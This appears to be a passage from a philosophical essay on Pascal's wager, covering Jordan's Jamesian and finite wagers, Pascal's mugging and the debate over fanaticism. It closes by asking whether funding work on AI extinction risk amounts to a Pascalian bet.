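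The rule applies only where the evidence for and against God is roughly balanced, so Pascal's near-certain atheist cannot use it. It also does not depend on how likely each god is. If someone thought the deviant deity a thousand times more probable than the traditional one, the table would look the same and the rule would still favour belief. Jordan can reply that the rule is for people who have no such probabilities. Duncan's claim that nobody can rank the two gods would help Jordan here, since it describes the kind of uncertainty he designed the rule for.

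The rule requires belief to do better in all other cases, so a single exception would stop it from selecting belief. Duncan points out in his 2008 review that religion might do society more harm than good, for example through war or intolerance. Nobody has shown that it does, but because the decision is made under uncertainty, the possibility should have its own column in the decision table. Belief might do worse in that column.

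Everything else depends on whether believers are happier than unbelievers if God does not exist. Jordan cites research that, according to Duncan, includes a review of many studies of religion and happiness, with at least one significant positive correlation in 80% of them. In the same review, weekly attendance at services is associated with 25–33% fewer deaths over follow-up periods of 5 to 28 years. Richard Sloan has criticised this research in a book, partly for failing to rule out other causes.

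Duncan's main objection is that happiness may be worth less when it comes from a false belief. In the deciding column no god exists, so the believer's religious happiness comes from a false belief. Suppose a believer has 100 units of happiness, 20 of them due to religion, and an unbeliever has 97. If falsehood reduces the value of those 20 units by a fifth, the believer's total falls to 96 and the rule favours unbelief. Since Jordan claims only that believers are at least slightly happier, a small reduction is enough to change the result.

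In *Jordan's Jamesian Wager*, Schellenberg (2008) questions whether the benefits come from belief in God in particular. He attributes them to community support, psychological integration and an optimistic view of the universe, which religions without a god also provide. He adds that people can have faith in a religious claim, and live by it, without believing it.

According to the summary on Internet Infidels' *Jeffrey Jordan* page, Jordan replied that there is little or no evidence of comparable benefits from nontheistic religions, and that such benefits would not help a naturalist. The second point is fair against someone who rejects all religion, but it does not address Schellenberg's claim about faith without belief. The mortality figures favour Schellenberg, because they measure how often people attend services, and unbelievers can attend too.

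## Very large finite payoffs, and arguments about AI priorities

By 1998 Jordan had stopped defending the infinite payoff. In *Pascal's wager revisited* he advised Pascalians to give salvation an enormous but finite value. That change removes the ties and the undefined sums, but the wager still relies on small chances of very large goods. Philosophers have since debated such chances outside religion, including when discussing how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI).

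### McClennen's argument

Jordan drew on an argument that Edward McClennen published in 1994, in a collection of essays on the wager that Jordan edited. Decision theorists usually justify the Expectation rule with axioms, which are simple conditions on a person's preferences, and prove that anyone who meets them all ranks acts by expected utility. One of the axioms in Luce and Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions* is Monotonicity. It requires a person choosing between two gambles with the same two prizes to prefer the one more likely to yield the better prize.

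Suppose one gamble offers a 0.6 chance of salvation and another a 0.4 chance, and the alternative in both is an ordinary life worth 0. McClennen's argument then has three steps:

1. Monotonicity requires a preference for the first gamble, since salvation is the better prize.
2. If salvation is worth ∞, the expected utilities are 0.6 × ∞ = ∞ and 0.4 × ∞ = ∞.
3. The Expectation rule requires indifference between gambles with equal expected utility, so a person has to violate either the rule or the axiom.

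With a finite prize there is no conflict. If salvation were worth 1,000, the gambles would be worth 600 and 400.

Jordan's 1993 tie-breaking rule adds to the Expectation rule by favouring the act most likely to bring the infinite payoff, which is the answer Monotonicity requires. In the third step of the argument, McClennen assumes that equal expected utility means indifference, but Jordan's Expectation rule only requires choosing an act with the greatest expected utility. One can do that and still prefer one of the tied acts on other grounds, so the 1993 proposal has a fair answer to this argument.

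Jordan's rule does not stop infinite utilities from violating a second axiom, continuity. Hájek and Jackson explain this axiom with a dial that controls the probability of getting the best of three options instead of the worst. Continuity says that at some setting of the dial, a person will find the gamble exactly as good as the middle option. Suppose the options are $100, $1 and $0, and the person values every dollar equally. The right setting is 0.01, or one in a billion if the best prize is a billion dollars instead. But if the best prize is salvation, worth ∞, no setting works, because the gamble is better than $1 at every positive probability and worse at zero. Jordan's rule doesn't help, because there is no tie to break. Any positive chance of salvation has infinite expected utility, and the dollar does not.

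A Pascalian might say that this is a reason to reject continuity, since nobody who believes salvation is infinitely good would expect any chance of it to be worth exactly a dollar. Jordan considers a similar reply, that theories built for finite values can't be expected to handle infinite ones. He answers that the Expectation rule is plausible because of the axioms. A Pascalian who discards them needs another reason for an unbeliever to follow the rule, and Jordan thinks finding one would be so hard that it is better to discard infinity.

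### The finite wager

A large finite payoff satisfies both axioms and also solves the problems in Jordan's 1993 article. If salvation is worth 1,000,000 and God's existence has a probability of 0.5, then on the figures used earlier, wagering outright is worth 499,995 and the coin toss is worth 249,997.5, so they don't tie. In the example with hell, a 0.44 chance of heaven adds 440,000 and a 0.01 chance of losing a million units subtracts only 10,000, so the chance of hell doesn't need to be ignored.

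The finite wager can persuade fewer people than the infinite one. Jordan thinks it can persuade two kinds of agnostic, those who think God's existence as likely as not and those who assign it no definite probability. Among atheists who give God's existence some chance below one half, he expects it to persuade the third with the highest probabilities and some of the middle third, but none of the rest.

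For agnostics who assign no probability to God's existence, Jordan relies on weak dominance, the principle that one should choose an act that is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better. This works only if believers lose nothing by believing when God does not exist. In the earlier figures, belief is worth −10 and unbelief 100 if there is no God, so belief doesn't dominate.

His estimate for atheists seems too pessimistic, because the reach of the wager depends on the size of the prize. If salvation is worth V and God's existence has probability p, belief comes out ahead on the earlier figures when

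p × (V + 210) > 110.

Someone who thinks there is a one in six chance that God exists should believe if V is more than 450. If V is a million, the wager works for anyone who puts the probability above about 1 in 9,100. At a probability of one in a million, V has to be about 110 million. Jordan notes that a greater prize makes up for a lower probability. Hájek and Jackson extend this point to the wager's whole human audience. Because that audience is finite, there is a smallest positive probability that any member gives to God, and some finite prize is large enough for everyone whose probability is at least that high.

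Making the prize finite but very large invites the suspicion that the Pascalian picked the number to get the result. An infinite prize at least had a theological basis. Rival gods also remain a problem, although a more manageable one. If a deviant deity offers unbelievers an equal prize and is more probable than Pascal's God, unbelief has the higher expected utility. Jordan suggests that a god who rewards and punishes contrary to ordinary fairness is untrustworthy, so its promises can't be counted on. That is a reason to discount the deviant deity's prize, but hardly to zero.

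Jordan defends the structure of the finite wager by comparing it with arguments about global warming. People argued that the possible harm was bad enough to justify precautions before the evidence was conclusive. One could dispute their probabilities, but Jordan sees nothing wrong with the form of the argument. The comparison suits someone who thinks God's existence is fairly likely, but it gives much less support to a wager on one chance in a million, because advocates of climate policy did not rest their case on odds that low.

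### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, shows what can happen when the odds are very long and the prize is finite. A mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun tries to talk Pascal out of his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and will keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. Handing over the wallet has an expected gain of

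(10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸) − 1 = 99 happy days,

so Pascal hands it over. He has been having doubts about infinite values, but the mugger assures him that the powers on offer are "strictly finite". Jordan's remedy of 1998 would not have saved the wallet.

Pascal's mistake may be to accept the same probability for every promise, however large. Earlier in the story he is more careful, giving the mugger one chance in 1,000 of returning with 100 livres but a much lower chance of returning with 20,000. If a promise ten times as large were always at least ten times less credible, bigger promises would never improve the deal. This assumption is sensible for money, since a mugger is unlikely to have much of it. It is harder to justify for magic, because someone who could create happy days might create a quadrillion as easily as ten.

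Hájek and Jackson report another reply, which is that for each mugger there may be another who would give the same reward for refusing, so the two possibilities would cancel out. But they cancel exactly only if they are equally likely, and the mugger argues that giving his word must count at least slightly in his favour.

### For and against fanaticism

Pascal's reasoning leads to fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny probability of a sufficiently greater good. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more than 10¹⁸ lives has a higher expected value than saving a million lives for certain. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) accepts this view. Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 who could either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future.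 He holds that funding the research is better even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

He admits that this is very counterintuitive, but argues that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. This weakens the intuitive case against fanaticism, but gives no reason to accept it.

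In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) give an argument for pursuing tiny chances of enormous payoffs, though they don't endorse its conclusion. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and the person dies that night.

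There are three ways to respond. One can accept that the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism. One can refuse some trade along the way, however large the gain, which they call timidity. Or one can deny that if each ticket is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first.

Timidity has odd consequences, although it sounds the most reasonable. A timid theory might say that a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives is no worse than a 0.099 chance of saving any number of lives, however great. But suppose we change the first rescue in steps. After the first step, if the 0.1 chance comes up, the rescue saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. That is surely better, since it would almost certainly save ten times as many people and at worst one fewer. The second step changes those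 numbers to 100,000 and 998. After 1,000 such steps, the rescue has a 0.099 chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every step was an improvement, this rescue is better than the original, and the timid theory is wrong.

The most natural way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value, but Wilkinson objects that this makes choices depend on irrelevant facts. Suppose the utility of n good lives is n/(n + 1,000,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Saving a million lives for certain has a utility of 0.5, while a 1% chance of saving a billion has an expected utility of about 0.01, so the sure thing is far better. But if one also counts ten billion people who lived in the past, whom neither act affects, the gamble adds about nine times as much expected utility as the sure thing. Wilkinson calls this the Egyptology Objection, because a donor would need to know how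 life went in ancient Egypt before choosing a charity.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above every guaranteed finite one. This creates a problem for a Pascalian who adopts Jordan's finite wager, replacing ∞ with a huge number, and accepts fanaticism so that the wager still applies to near-certain atheists. They have to say how to treat the remaining chance that heaven is infinitely good. Under a reckless theory, that chance determines the choice, so the wager depends on an infinite payoff again.

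Philosophers have not settled the dispute. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that completely rejecting fanaticism conflicts with three very plausible principles, but he derives only a weak version of fanaticism, and that requires more contentious premises. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, examines the arguments about distant events, and Hájek and Jackson report his conclusion that there are plausible principles on both sides. The case against a simple upper limit on value seems strong, but it doesn't follow that anyone should pay the mugger, since one can doubt his probabilities without adopting such a limit.

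### Is work on AI risk a Pascalian bet?

Critics sometimes compare efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe with Pascal's Wager. The writer Cory Doctorow does so in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (Pluralistic, 2026), written after a public debate with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks it irresponsible not to guard against dangerous AI. Doctorow asks how anyone would know that they had lost the bet. He points to the more than $1.4 trillion already spent on AI, and to plans to spend more if intelligence fails to appear. His question is a good one for investors who keep putting in more money. It has less force against Bengio, who is asking for protection against the technology, since people don't regret buying fire insurance when their house doesn't burn down.

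The other common answer is that the danger is not improbable. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay on Ozy Brennan's blog, draws on conversations with people who work in AI safety about how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They gave numbers like 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. The author is wary of groupthink among them and would guess about 1%, but that is enough for the argument, because people reason about 1% chances all the time. Like Jordan, the author compares the case with acting on climate change before the evidence was complete.

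This is a good reply to anyone who says that the world should ignore AI risk because it is so unlikely, but it does not show that any particular person's work on the problem is worthwhile. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, illustrates this with a story. God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the offer is still a mugging because paying the stranger has only a tiny chance of preventing hell.

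Thornley thinks an individual's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough to escape the charge, partly because most readers are within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI laboratory. This is weak evidence, since the same is true of many people who have no influence on either. A LessWrong commenter on Thornley's essay objected that the debate is usually about what governments should do. Thornley accepted that if the risk is high, a government can probably reduce it.

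An illustrative example shows how much depends on the details. Suppose a grant of $100,000 lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a billion. If the risk was 10%, it is now 9.9999999%. The expected number of lives saved depends on which lives one counts:

| Lives at stake | Number | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 8 |
| Ten more centuries, at 10 billion lives each | 10¹¹ | 100 |
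| A very long future | 10¹⁶ | 10 million |

Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate that a malaria charity prevents one young child's death for every $3,710, so the same $100,000 would prevent about 27. The AI grant is the worse choice if only people alive now count, but better by a factor of hundreds of thousands if 10¹⁶ future lives are included. The second row applies if the risk of extinction stays at 10% a century, because humanity would then last about ten centuries on average. People who think the danger is great therefore also have to think that it will soon fall if they are to expect a very long future. The comparison is just as sensitive to how much the grant reduces the risk. If it lowered the risk by one in 100 million, it would save 80 present lives and beat the malaria charity even without counting future lives.

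Suppose the donor ignores any chance below one in a million of making a difference. The grant then has no value to the donor, however many lives are at stake. But 10,000 such grants would together lower the risk by 1 in 100,000, which is above the cutoff. If 10,000 donors all apply the rule, none of them gives and the risk stays the same. One in a million may also be too high a cutoff, since *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against risks of that size.

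Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine longtermism, the view that the far future matters most morally, and that one should consider what a group can achieve together. According to a summary of her paper, spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce extinction risk by at least 1 in 100,000, which matches the 10,000 grants in the example. Considering the group does not strengthen the case for giving the mugger money. If 10,000 people give him their wallets, he is no more likely to have magical powers, and if he is lying, they all lose them. Grants add up only to the extent that they succeed or fail independently, so 10,000 grants for one mistaken research programme would be more like the wallets.

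A grant can also do harm. A commenter on Thornley's essay observed that many people in the field think some respected projects increase the danger, though they disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that the calculation has to include this. If a grant has three chances in a billion of preventing extinction and two in a billion of causing it, it lowers the net risk by one in a billion. This subtraction works when the values are finite, but when they are infinite it becomes ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. That is a problem for Derek Leben's 2020 article *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*. According to Hájek and Jackson, Leben argues that the risks of pursuing AI outweigh the benefits because it might lead to an infinite loss. But AI might also prevent an infinite loss from some other cause.

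Hájek and Jackson don't apply Jordan's 1993 article to AI, and neither do Thornley, Doctorow or the essay on Brennan's blog. Jordan's rule of neglecting remote possibilities would give no clear answer about the grant, because the answer depends on how the outcomes are divided. If the outcomes are extinction and survival, with probabilities of about 10% and 90%, neither is remote, so the grant keeps its full value. If "extinction that this grant would have prevented" is a separate outcome, its probability is one in a billion and Jordan's rule excludes it. Thornley's stranger benefits from the same ambiguity, because heaven and hell each have a probability of one half.

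Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful rule, tail discounting, which removes the ambiguity by grouping outcomes according to their value. It gives almost no weight to an outcome if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the threshold. Twenty deviant deities with a combined probability of 0.01 would then count as a single 0.01 chance of hell, so a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would not exclude them. But the rule also gives full weight to the grant and the stranger's offer. Kosonen adds in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* that people who follow it can end up paying for something they could have kept for free.
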